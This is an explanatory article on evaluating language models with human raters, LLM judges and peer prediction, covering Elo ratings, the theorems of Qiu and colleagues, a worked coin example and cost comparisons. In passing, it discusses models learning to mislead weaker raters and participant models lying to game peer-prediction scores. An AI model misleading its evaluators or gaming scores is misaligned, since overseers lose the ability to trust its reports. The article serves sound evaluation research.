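# Evaluating frontier AI models with peer prediction, human raters and LLM judges: cost, speed and limits

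## What does it take to evaluate a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. People use these models for equations, software and business reports, and developers release new ones every few months. Evaluating a model means finding out how good its answers are. A developer needs to know whether a new version improves on the previous one, and before a release somebody has to decide whether the model is good and safe enough for the public. The usual tool is a benchmark, which is a set of questions and a method of scoring the answers.

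An answer that runs to several pages is harder to score than one that is just a number. Human raters, either lay people or experts, can read the answers and mark or compare them. A second language model, called an LLM judge, can do this instead, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The third option is peer prediction, a family of methods that reward an answer for helping to predict what others answer to the same question.

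### The four jobs

Evaluating a language model involves four jobs. Someone writes the questions, someone writes the answer key (the stored reference answers), and a person or program grades the model's answers. Someone also checks whether the questions make sense, whether the key matches the ground truth (the correct answer, known independently of the models under evaluation), and whether the grader grades properly.

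Two questions from MT-bench show how much grading tasks vary. MT-bench is a set of 80 questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote by hand for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). One question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). The answer key is a single number, 0, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic (32 − 18 − 14 = 0), and a few lines of code can grade the answer. Another question asks for a short report on how GDP, inflation and unemployment move together and how fiscal and monetary policy affect them. It has no single correct answer, so its key would have to be a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must get right, and writing one takes someone who knows economics. The alternative is to skip the key and ask a grader which of two reports is better.

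An LLM judge can do the grading, but it grades more accurately with a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judge answers to ten mathematics questions, each in two orders of presentation. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step first, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging had misled it. Ten questions and a 2023 model are weak evidence about today's judges, but the example shows that a model can be able to solve a problem and still misgrade someone else's solution to it.

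With peer prediction, nobody has to supply the 0 for the polynomial or a rubric for the economics report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proposes a version for language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question, and another model, the expert, estimates how likely each answer is, with and without seeing one of the other answers. An answer earns a high score if seeing it improves the expert's predictions. The expert can be far weaker than the participants. In one experiment it had 135 million parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size), while each participant had 8 billion. The expert's job is to assign probabilities to text, so nobody has to trust its opinion of the answer. The experiments do assume that the expert is honest, on the argument that weak models tend not to deceive.

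An evaluation still needs questions. Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 from existing test sets such as MATH and MMLU. They computed the scores without the answer keys, then used the keys to check whether the scores tracked correctness. For practical use, they recommend testing several candidate experts on a small set of tasks with known answers. This means only a sample of the questions needs an answer key, and that sample belongs to the fourth job.

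| Job | Human raters | LLM judge | Peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Someone must do it | Someone must do it | Someone must do it |
| Writing the answer key | A number for the polynomial; a rubric for the report, or no key if raters only compare answers | As for human raters; a key makes the judge more accurate | Unnecessary |
| Grading | People who can tell a good answer from a bad one | A model that can tell a good answer from a bad one | A model, possibly weak, that predicts answers from other answers |
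| Checking | Further raters or experts | Usually a comparison with human ratings | A sample of questions with known answers |

### Absolute and relative scores

An absolute score, such as the percentage of correct answers, measures a model against a fixed standard. For open-ended answers, the standard can be a set of criteria written by experts. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, has 100 professional tasks on long documents, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for grading them. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. This score is meaningful without comparison to other models, because it tells readers that about two-thirds of the model's answers failed at least one criterion.

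A relative score only ranks models. It suits cases where graders cannot agree on a scale, which is why the public website Chatbot Arena uses it. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that it is hard to get many different people to follow a consistent marking scheme, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

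Votes on pairs become a ranking through a rating system of the kind that chess players know as Elo. Each model gets a number R, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance that one model wins a vote against the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a one-half chance of winning a vote. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 50 points means a win in about 57% of votes. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The original Elo procedure instead adjusts the ratings after every game, so recent games weigh more. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group behind the website, explains that the site switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023 because most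 language models don't change after release and the site has the full record of votes. *Arena-Rank*, a software package from LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, fits the same model.

Such a system is useful because it can compare models that were never paired in a vote. If A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, then A's rating is 800 points above C's, and the formula gives A odds of 100 to 1 over C. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names two of the assumptions this requires: the comparisons must be an unbiased sample, and a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other.

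Quality must also fit on a single scale, but judgments are not always consistent with one. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, note that an LLM judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. People disagree with one another, too. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 was among the top five in the overall ranking but came last when they counted only votes in Afro-Asiatic languages.

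Ratings have no natural zero. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes GPT-5.5 at 1000 on one of the company's Elo scales and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on another. The second scale covers professional work products. In autumn 2026, the company's leaderboard on that scale had Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 and the next two models at 1857 and 1856. Each rating had a margin of 25 to 27 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain. The ratings also don't measure whether the work is fit for an employer to use.

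A judge can correctly pick the better of two answers and still assess that answer wrongly, as in an example that Zheng and colleagues use to introduce LLM judges. A user asks how bond purchases by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, affect daily life. One model gives a garbled, repetitive reply. The other claims in fluent prose that the purchases may push up interest rates on mortgages and car loans. GPT-4 reasonably prefers the second answer, but wrongly calls it "relevant and accurate", since bond purchases normally push interest rates down.

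Peer prediction also yields relative scores. Qiu and colleagues argue that developers need relative scores, that evaluators could convert them into Elo-type ratings, and that they also work for pre-release checks. However, a release decision involves a threshold, and evaluators can tell from a ranking that a new model meets it only if they already know that a lower-ranked model does.

### From human ratings to LLM judges

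For years researchers graded generated text with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. Li and colleagues write that these formulas miss much of what makes a text good, such as its logic, and that human ratings, which could capture these qualities, take a lot of time and money. Chat assistants made the problem worse, because their users ask open-ended questions that have no reference text.

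Two answers to this question appeared within weeks of each other. On 3 May 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published the first leaderboard built from votes on their website. In June, the MT-bench paper named LLM-as-a-judge. Others had already tried the idea, and the paper's contribution was to test it against about 3,000 votes by experts and 3,000 by the public. GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. It matched people with a fraction of the effort, and thousands of papers on the subject followed.

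*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happened too fast. Researchers mostly validate LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores, but they have collected the human scores inconsistently, with vague instructions and shifting definitions. The paper's example is SummEval, a standard collection of rated summaries. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. Later studies asked LLM judges to score fluency from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, often one summary at a time, and one of these studies didn't define fluency at all. Agreement under such conditions is weak evidence that judge and rater measure the same thing. These problems show that the fourth job has lagged behind the third, not that the judges are bad.

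By late 2026, LLM judges are a standard part of evaluation. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, a widely followed overall score. Three of them, with 30% of the weight, use programs to test whether the model completed a task. LLMs do at least part of the grading in four others, which carry 45%. The simplest use is on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard questions with known answers, where the LLM only decides whether the model's answer is equivalent to the key. The most elaborate is on AA-Briefcase, which simulates weeks of office work. There, LLMs from three companies share the grading to limit the advantage a model might get from a judge in its own family. None of the nine evaluations lists human raters or peer prediction as a scoring method. Human work has shifted from grading to preparing the tasks and rubrics, though Arena still collects votes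 from the public.

### When the model is stronger than the evaluator

A new model may be better than the model that grades it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the AA-Briefcase judges, scored 28.2% on GDP.pdf, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2%. The difference in strength between a judge and the model it grades is called the capability gap. Qiu and colleagues measure it as the ratio of the two models' parameter counts.

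The gap does little harm where checking is easier than solving. MT-bench follows its polynomial with a harder task, finding x such that f(x) = 0. A grader who couldn't find the solution x = 2 can still check it by substitution. Confirming that no other real solution exists takes more skill, since the grader has to factor the polynomial into (x − 2)(4x² + 8x + 7) and see that the second factor is never zero for real x. The economics report offers hardly any such shortcut. A rater who knows less than the model can judge the style and apparent thoroughness but will miss the mistake about interest rates. Training a model to please such raters can reward it for being convincing rather than correct, and Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to mislead people in this way.

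Chess has long had this problem. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that anyone can see which side won a game, but no human can reliably grade a single move by an engine that plays better than every human. They looked for errors indirectly. Rotating a board doesn't change who should win if there are no pawns and castling is impossible, yet in rare cases the engine Leela Chess Zero changed its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69% after a rotation. At least one of the two estimates had to be wrong, though the test could not show which.

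A model is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best available human evaluators on that task. Qiu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for models that surpass people at most reasoning tasks, but the narrower sense is more useful for evaluation. Leela is superhuman at chess but cannot write about economics. A language model may likewise surpass its raters' abilities in one field and be well within them in another. Even where it surpasses them, a won game or a passed software test still counts as evidence.

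Qiu and colleagues claim that peer prediction resists deception better as the capability gap widens, and that it costs much less than human evaluation for frontier models, the most capable of their time. If both claims hold, the method would work best in the cases where human raters and LLM judges struggle most. Whether they hold depends on how much each of the three methods costs for the reliability it provides. Even with a cheap method, people would still have to write the questions and check the results. It is unclear whether they can keep doing both as models become more capable, or whether their work will become the limit on evaluation.

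## How can peer prediction score answers without an answer key?

Someone who knows more about a question can often guess how others will answer it, and peer prediction builds on this. Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea in their slides with a geometry problem, which asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels along a circle of radius 4, a distance of 8π, and each rotation covers 2π. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the two radii. When the problem appeared in the SAT, an American college admission test, in 1982, the answer key was wrong because the person who set the problem got it wrong.

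Suppose a layperson asks Alice and Bob to solve a problem and guess each other's answer. Alice answers 4 and guesses that Bob will answer 3, because she knows that 3 is a tempting mistake. Bob answers 3 and guesses that Alice will too. Only Alice guessed correctly, so the layperson can conclude that she probably knows more, even without being able to solve the problem.

This simple version assumes that Alice and Bob are honest. If each earns a reward for predicting the other and for being hard to predict, Bob can cheat by guessing Alice's answer as well as he can while answering the geometry question at random. Qiu and colleagues describe a remedy in which Alice and Bob only answer the question, and a third person, Carol, does the predicting. Carol predicts Bob's answer with and without seeing Alice's, and Alice's reward depends on how much her answer helped. Random answers don't help Carol,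 so they earn nothing. This remedy comes from work in economics and computer science that started with product reviews.

### From product reviews to mutual information

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) named peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, published in *Management Science* in 2005. They wanted websites to be able to pay for honest ratings that nobody can check against an objective outcome. Their example shows why paying raters to agree with each other is a bad idea. A product is good or bad with equal probability. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. After a bad experience, a buyer still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so if she is paid only for agreement, she will report a good experience.

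Miller and colleagues instead let the website turn her rating into a forecast of the next buyer's rating, and pay her for the accuracy of the forecast. This takes a scoring rule, a formula that compares a forecast with what happened. Most later work uses the logarithmic scoring rule:

score = ln q

Here q is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. Reporting 90% would lower it to −0.76, and reporting 50% would lower it to −0.69. The rule is strictly proper, which means a forecaster maximises her expected score only by reporting what she believes.

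The same logic applies to the buyer with the bad experience. If she reports it, the website forecasts a 54% chance that the next buyer will give a good rating. This matches her own belief, and her expected score is −0.69. If she lies, the website forecasts 71%, which she thinks is too high, and her expected score falls to about −0.75. Honesty is therefore her best response if the next buyer is honest too. This makes honest reporting a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no buyer can gain by changing only her own strategy.

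*Eliciting Informative Feedback* left two problems open, which *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names as the main obstacles to using the method. First, the website must know the prior, meaning all the probabilities in the example (50%, 85% and 45%). Second, honesty is only one of several equilibria, and others may give higher scores. If all buyers report a good experience whatever happened to them, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, while honest buyers score −0.63 on average. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) cites an online experiment in which participants did find such an equilibrium, coordinating on the best-paid report.

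Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need to know the prior. Respondents give an answer and forecast how everyone else will answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Suppose 100 people try the rolling-circle problem. Eighty answer 3 and expect only 5% of people to answer 4. The other twenty answer 4 and expect 20% to do so. The average forecast for the answer 4 is then 8%, but its actual share is 20%, so it scores highly even though most people disagree with it. Answering honestly maximises a respondent's expected score, even if they believe they are in the minority. However, as Schoenebeck and Yu point out, Prelec's proof requires an infinite number of respondents and assumes that they are all alike in how their opinions relate to the truth.

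Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, gave the field a common principle, which is to pay people the mutual information between their report and a peer's report. Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another:

I(X; Y) = average of ln [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The fraction compares how often two reports occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If the reports are unrelated, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is useful as a payment because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. Under this theorem, nothing people do to their information before reporting it, including lying, leaving things out or adding noise, can increase its mutual information with someone else's report. Paying for mutual information also deals with the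 buyers who all report a good experience, because a report that never varies has no mutual information with anything.

Nobody can observe mutual information directly, so a payment scheme has to estimate it, for example by counting how often each pair of answers occurs across many similar questions. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, explain that no estimator based on a finite number of answers gets the standard measure right on average. Other measures with the same useful properties have such estimators, but for yes-or-no questions the estimators need at least four answers from each person if the number is fixed in advance. Each person must also follow the same strategy on every question.

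Schoenebeck and Yu instead ask someone for the probabilities, which works with a single question and with people who differ from one another. In their example, three friends have watched a political debate. Chloe is the source, Bob is the target and Alice is the expert. Alice states how likely Bob is to name a certain winner, first without knowing Chloe's opinion and then knowing it. Let q be the probability Alice first gave to Bob's actual opinion, and q⁺ the probability she gave to it after learning Chloe's. Alice earns ln q + ln q⁺, so she does best by stating her real beliefs both times. Bob earns nothing, and Chloe earns ln q⁺ − 3 ln q. Since Bob and Chloe learn only afterwards which of them was the source, both have a reason to be honest.

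The factor 3 makes the payments to the three friends add up to 2(ln q⁺ − ln q), twice the improvement in Alice's prediction. The friends as a group therefore earn most when Chloe's report is as informative as possible about Bob's, which happens when everyone is honest. The only other equilibria that pay as much are those where people consistently relabel their answers, for example by naming the loser whenever they are asked for the winner. According to Schoenebeck and Yu, Kong and Schoenebeck had already proved that no scheme that doesn't use the prior can make honesty pay more than relabelling.

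### The algorithm

The method of Qiu and colleagues extends this scheme to any number of participants and experts, all of them language models. For each question, Algorithm 1 in their paper works as follows:

1. Each of the n participants answers the question. Call the answers A_1 to A_n.
2. The program picks one participant as the source s, another as the target t, and one of the m experts.
3. The expert gives the probability of the target's answer without having seen the source's answer, Pr(A_t), and again after seeing it, Pr(A_t | A_s).
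4. The source earns log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t).
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for all pairs of participants and all experts. A participant's score is its average reward as a source.

The score is positive if the source's answer raised the probability the expert gave to the target's answer, and negative if it lowered that probability. Some answers are easy to predict even without the source's answer, so the score subtracts log Pr(A_t) from the first term to leave only the change due to the source. As printed, the loops in Algorithm 1 also let a participant be its own target, which would reward answers merely for being unusual, but the proofs and a second version of the algorithm exclude this case.

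Step 3 uses a language model to calculate how probable an answer is, which no one could do offhand for a particular 500-word solution to a mathematics problem. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Qiu and colleagues give the expert a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. The prompt contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer. The program then forces the expert to produce Bob's exact answer and records its log-probability. A second prompt leaves Alice out and gives the other term.

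The expert thus predicts the full text, including the reasoning, which contributes most of the score because it is much longer than the final result. Other methods split up the text differently. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several scores that also use language models to estimate mutual information, but between an answer and a reference text. One works with tokens, another breaks each text into a list of statements, and a third has a model consider each text as a whole.

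Algorithm 1 also scores the expert, using log Pr(A_t | A_s) + log Pr(A_t), which rewards accurate probabilities in the same way as Alice's payment in the debate example. Qiu and colleagues didn't use this score in their experiments, but included it because even weak models may be untrustworthy in the future.

### An example with a coin

In an example simple enough to score by hand, two participants, a source and a target, each get an imperfect look at a fair coin toss. The source sees the correct side 90% of the time and the target 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

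Suppose the expert knows these percentages but not how the coin landed. Before it sees the source's answer, it gives the target a 0.5 probability of reporting heads. If the source reports heads, the expert raises that probability to 0.74, which leaves 0.26 for tails. When the two answers agree, the source scores ln(0.74/0.5) = 0.392 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. When they disagree, it scores ln(0.26/0.5) = −0.654 nats. An honest source's expected score is 0.74 × 0.392 − 0.26 × 0.654 = 0.120 nats, which is the mutual information between the two answers.

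| What the source does | Agreement with the target | Expected score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what it saw | 74% | +0.120 |
| Answers at random | 50% | −0.131 |
| Reports the opposite of what it saw | 26% | −0.382 |

Lying lowers a source's expected score more than guessing does, because it moves the expert towards the wrong prediction most of the time. Knowing more raises the expected score. A source that always sees the right side would agree with the target 80% of the time and have an expected score of 0.193 nats.

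These are averages, and single scores can mislead. In 18% of tosses, the honest source is right and the target is wrong, so the source loses 0.654 nats despite answering correctly. In another 2%, both are wrong and the source gains 0.392 nats. An evaluator needs many questions for these errors to average out.

The penalties for lying and guessing also depend on the expert assuming that the source reports what it saw. If the expert knew that the source was guessing, it would ignore the answer, and the score would be zero. If it knew that the source always reports the opposite of what it saw, it would reverse the answer, and the liar would score the same 0.120 nats as an honest source. No scheme of this kind can rule out this relabelling. It could matter in practice because the expert's prompt contains three earlier answers from the same source, and a capable expert might learn from them how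 to interpret the next one.

### The two theorems

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about when honesty is the best strategy. Both assume that each participant has its own answer, which no one else can see. A participant is honest if it reports this answer, whether or not the answer is correct, and deceptive if it reports something else. An honest expert reports the probabilities it actually assigns.

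Theorem 1 assumes a shared prior, meaning that all participants and experts agree on how likely every combination of personal answers is, as if they all knew the 90% and the 80% in the coin example. The scoring program doesn't need these numbers as input. If everyone's payoff is their score, it is then an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, so no participant or expert can raise its expected score by being the only one to deviate. This makes the method incentive compatible. The theorem also states that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff.

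The proof that a participant can't gain by lying uses the same reasoning as the weather forecaster example. The expert treats the source's report as honest, so a false report leads it to a different forecast from the one the source's real information would support. That forecast scores worse on average under the logarithmic rule, which lowers the source's expected score. The comparison with other equilibria uses the data processing inequality. An honest participant's expected score is the average mutual information between its answer and its peers' answers, and by this inequality, neither its own lies nor theirs can increase that information.

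Qiu and colleagues make their claim about other equilibria for every agent, but they prove it only for participants, and it doesn't hold for an expert rewarded with its own score. If all participants always answer "heads", the expert can predict every answer with certainty and scores 0, the highest possible value, while an expert that faces honest and varied answers always scores below 0. Participants would still prefer honesty, since identical answers earn them nothing. In Schoenebeck and Yu's scheme, the factor 3 makes honesty best for the group's total reward, a property that Qiu and colleagues gave up to get a more stable evaluation score. The exception for experts does no harm as long as nobody trains them on their scores.

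Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, because models learn from different data. Theorem 2 replaces it with three weaker assumptions:

- The priors of all participants and experts are independent draws from the same population of priors.
- Within any one prior, there is a limit to how strongly one participant's answer can point to another's. The constant I₀ measures this limit.
- Between priors, there is a limit to how far two models can disagree about the probability of an answer. The constant L₀ measures this one.

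With large enough pools of participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by being the only one to lie. The intuition is that a participant might tailor a lie to the beliefs of one particular expert, but not to those of a large and varied crowd. The theorem requires a slightly different algorithm, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm. The number of participants n and the number of experts m must both be at least

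(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

where |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Putting in numbers shows how demanding this is. Take a multiple-choice question with four options, set I₀ and L₀ to 1 and δ to 5%, and let ε be 0.1 nats, which is almost as much as the honest source earned in the coin example. The formula then asks for about 1,500 participants and as many experts. If the answers can be any text of fewer than 1,024 characters, it asks for about 1.6 million of each. The proof in the appendix even arrives at ε² where the theorem has ε, which would make the pools larger still.

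Qiu and colleagues trained a model on peer prediction scores in an experiment with four participants and one expert. Meeting the theorem's bound on pool size is sufficient but not necessary, so small pools may work well, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem does give a reason to expect larger and more varied pools to help.

It is also doubtful that a very weak expert satisfies the assumptions of either theorem. Qiu and colleagues argue that a large capability gap fits their theory especially well, because the theory is about participants with private information that the expert lacks. They are right that the expert need not know the answer, but the theorems do require it to know how reliable the participants are and to draw the right conclusion from what the source reports. The expert in the coin example does both without knowing how the coin landed. A language model with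 135 million parameters may be unable to follow a proof well enough to see what it implies about another model's solution. Any evidence that weak experts work therefore has to come from experiments.

### From honest answers to a correct ranking

Both theorems are about incentives, so they apply to models that try to maximise the score, either because they were trained to or because they reason about how to raise it while answering. Most models that an evaluator wants to compare do not try to maximise it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, from the theory alone, one would expect the evaluation to work only for models trained on the score. They therefore rely on experiments for their claim that it also works for ordinary models.

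Xu and colleagues call a score strategically aligned if nobody can raise it without adding relevant information, and statistically aligned if it rises and falls with quality as people judge it. The theorems of Qiu and colleagues are about strategic alignment. Ranking existing models requires scores that track quality, and the coin example shows that scores can fail to do so even when everyone is honest.

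With only two participants, the score cannot separate them if the expert's probabilities are consistent. Mutual information is symmetric, so the participant that is right 80% of the time helps the expert predict the one that is right 90% of the time exactly as much as the other way round. Both expect 0.120 nats, and their scores are equal on every toss. This is true even though the rolling-circle problem, in which Alice can predict Bob but Bob cannot predict Alice, suggests that the better-informed participant should win. A language model's probabilities need not be consistent, and Qiu and colleagues report that the method often does tell an honest model from a deceptive one when there are only two. Since consistent probabilities would produce a tie, that success must come from how actual experts behave.

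A third participant breaks the tie. Suppose it is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the others'. The best participant still averages 0.120 nats. The two weaker ones score 0.120 when they predict the best one but only 0.066 when they predict each other, so they average 0.093 and correctly rank below it.

Now suppose that the two weaker participants always make the same errors, as two models trained on the same data might. Each is still right 80% of the time but now predicts the other perfectly, which earns it ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Each one's average score rises to 0.407, more than three times that of the most accurate participant. In both cases, all three participants are honest and Theorem 1 holds.

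## What does each method cost, and how long does it take?

The coin example needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but with real questions a language model has to read several long answers to produce a single score, and that computing costs money. Qiu and colleagues claim that peer prediction is much cheaper and faster than human evaluation. They report running times for peer prediction and for an LLM judge, but they didn't measure any human evaluation. Simple arithmetic can supply the missing comparison, and it supports their claim well for the grading itself.

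### The published running times

A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most language models. Qiu and colleagues used NVIDIA A100s, which many cloud companies rent out. They estimate that a peer prediction run on about 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 GPU hours, with two participants of 8 billion parameters each and one expert of 7 billion. An LLM judge with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 GPU hours to grade one 8-billion-parameter model on the same questions.

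The paper describes the difference as overhead accepted in return for better resistance to deception. The peer prediction run evaluates two models and the judge's run only one, so the overhead per model is smaller than the totals suggest. Per model, peer prediction takes 10 to 40 GPU hours and the judge takes 10 to 30.

These figures are for small participants, but the expert's computation would be much the same for a frontier model, because reading a 500-word answer takes the same amount whichever model wrote it. The expert's size matters more. A model's arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to its parameter count, so replacing the 7-billion-parameter expert with the 135-million-parameter one would cut the expert's computation by a factor of about 50. Answer length matters too, but the paper is inconsistent about it. Its technical appendix caps answers at 512 tokens (roughly 400 words),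 while its FAQ gives 300 to 1,000 words as typical. If the running times are for the shorter answers, a run with 1,000-word answers would take two or three times as long.

Generating the answers is a separate expense that depends on which models take part. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 37,000 answers of 500 tokens cost $370, and a model that reasons at length can cost many times that. All three methods require answers from the model under evaluation. Peer prediction also requires answers from at least one other model, whereas a person or an LLM judge can grade one model without answers from another. An evaluator can reduce this extra expense by saving the old model's answers and reusing them when the next version arrives.

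### What LLM judges have cost in practice

The price of an LLM judge depends mostly on how much it has to read and write. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports a cheap example from the software company EPAM Systems. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, translated 1,802 files of database code from Oracle's dialect into that of PostgreSQL, another database system, for about $1.20. A larger model, GPT-4.1 mini, then scored every file from 0 to 10 on criteria such as correctness and clarity, for about $3. The judging cost about two and a half times as much as the translation, but the total was only about $4.

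The $4 covered only calls to models. In a related experiment with 216 pieces of database code, a full run cost $3 to $4, and a comparison with a real Oracle database confirmed that 108 of the translations were correct. The team also read every failed translation by hand, and the $3 to $4 can't include their time. Grynets and colleagues repeat their runs and add control runs without the component they are testing, which they estimate makes an evaluation two to three times as expensive as a naive one.

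*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can replicate AI research papers, is at the expensive end. Grading one submission with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge costs about $66, or about $10 in a variant of the benchmark called Code-Dev. The judge grades each requirement in a rubric separately. Because a submission can contain more code than fits into the prompt, the judge receives the paper, the full rubric and the ten files it ranked as most relevant to that requirement.

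*PaperBench* describes this as much cheaper and faster than hiring an expert. The claim is plausible, because $66 buys 40 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour, which is not much for checking a body of code against a detailed rubric. Still, the two judges' prices per item differ by a factor of about 40,000. Judging 37,000 answers at $66 each would cost $2.4 million.

### A price for 37,000 answers

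Renting an A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory costs between $0.95 and $5.03 an hour without a long-term commitment, with a median of $2.70, according to Thunder Compute's (2026) comparison of 13 providers. Thunder Compute rents out GPUs itself and is the second cheapest in its table, so an independent list is useful. IntuitionLabs' *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026), by a consultancy that doesn't rent out chips, lists the same price for Amazon ($3.43) and somewhat different ones for smaller providers, such as $2.79 instead of $3.19 at Lambda. The median is good enough for a rough comparison.

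In the EPAM case, GPT-4.1 mini, an LLM judge running on another company's servers, cost about 0.17 cents per item. The items were translated files averaging about 1,000 tokens, similar in length to the answers here, so judging 37,000 answers would cost about $62. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, and a frontier model that writes out its reasoning might cost 20 times as much, or about $1,200.

A lay rater might need two minutes to read and grade a short answer, or about 1,230 hours for 37,000 answers. A specialist checking difficult proofs might need 30 minutes per answer, or 18,500 hours in total, which is more than nine years of full-time work. The table assumes that one person grades each answer, and that a lay rater costs $20 an hour and a specialist $100. These wages are illustrative, and the total cost is proportional to them.

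| Method | Price assumed | Work per model | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction, 7-billion-parameter expert | $2.70 per GPU hour | 10–40 GPU hours | $27–108 |
| LLM judge, 7 billion parameters | $2.70 per GPU hour | 10–30 GPU hours | $27–81 |
| LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.17 cents per answer | 37,000 calls | about $62 |
| Lay raters, 2 minutes per answer | $20 per hour | 1,230 hours | about $25,000 |
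| Specialists, 30 minutes per answer | $100 per hour | 18,500 hours | $1.85 million |

Peer prediction costs about $200 per model, even at 40 GPU hours per model and the highest rental price on the list. A lay rater who takes two minutes per answer would have to work for 16 cents an hour to match that. Qiu and colleagues are therefore right that their method is cheaper than human grading of the same answers, by a factor of more than 100, and this conclusion hardly depends on the wage. An LLM judge that reads short answers is also cheaper than human grading by a factor of more than 100, so low cost is no reason to prefer peer prediction to a judge.

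An evaluator who employs people is unlikely to ask them to grade 37,000 answers, though. The coin example with three independent participants gives a rough estimate of how many are needed. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish the participant that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, with a difference in scores of twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With an answer key, this takes about 100 questions. Peer prediction takes about 300 because its scores vary more from one question to the next, even though the expert in the example has perfectly accurate probabilities. Halving the gap in accuracy roughly quadruples both numbers.

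Lay raters would take 33 hours to grade a sample of 1,000 answers and cost about $670, which most developers can easily afford. Specialists would take 500 hours and cost $50,000. The savings from automatic grading therefore matter most for difficult questions and for developers who evaluate many intermediate versions of a model. With 20 versions, having specialists grade the sample would cost $1 million, while peer prediction on all 37,000 questions would cost at most about $2,200.

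Automatic grading doesn't eliminate the cost of specialists, because choosing the expert still takes a small set of tasks with known answers. This costs little if an answer key already exists, but for new questions at the frontier, people have to establish the correct answers first. If specialists spend 30 minutes on each of 500 answers, they work 250 hours and cost $25,000, more than 200 times the largest GPU bill in the table.

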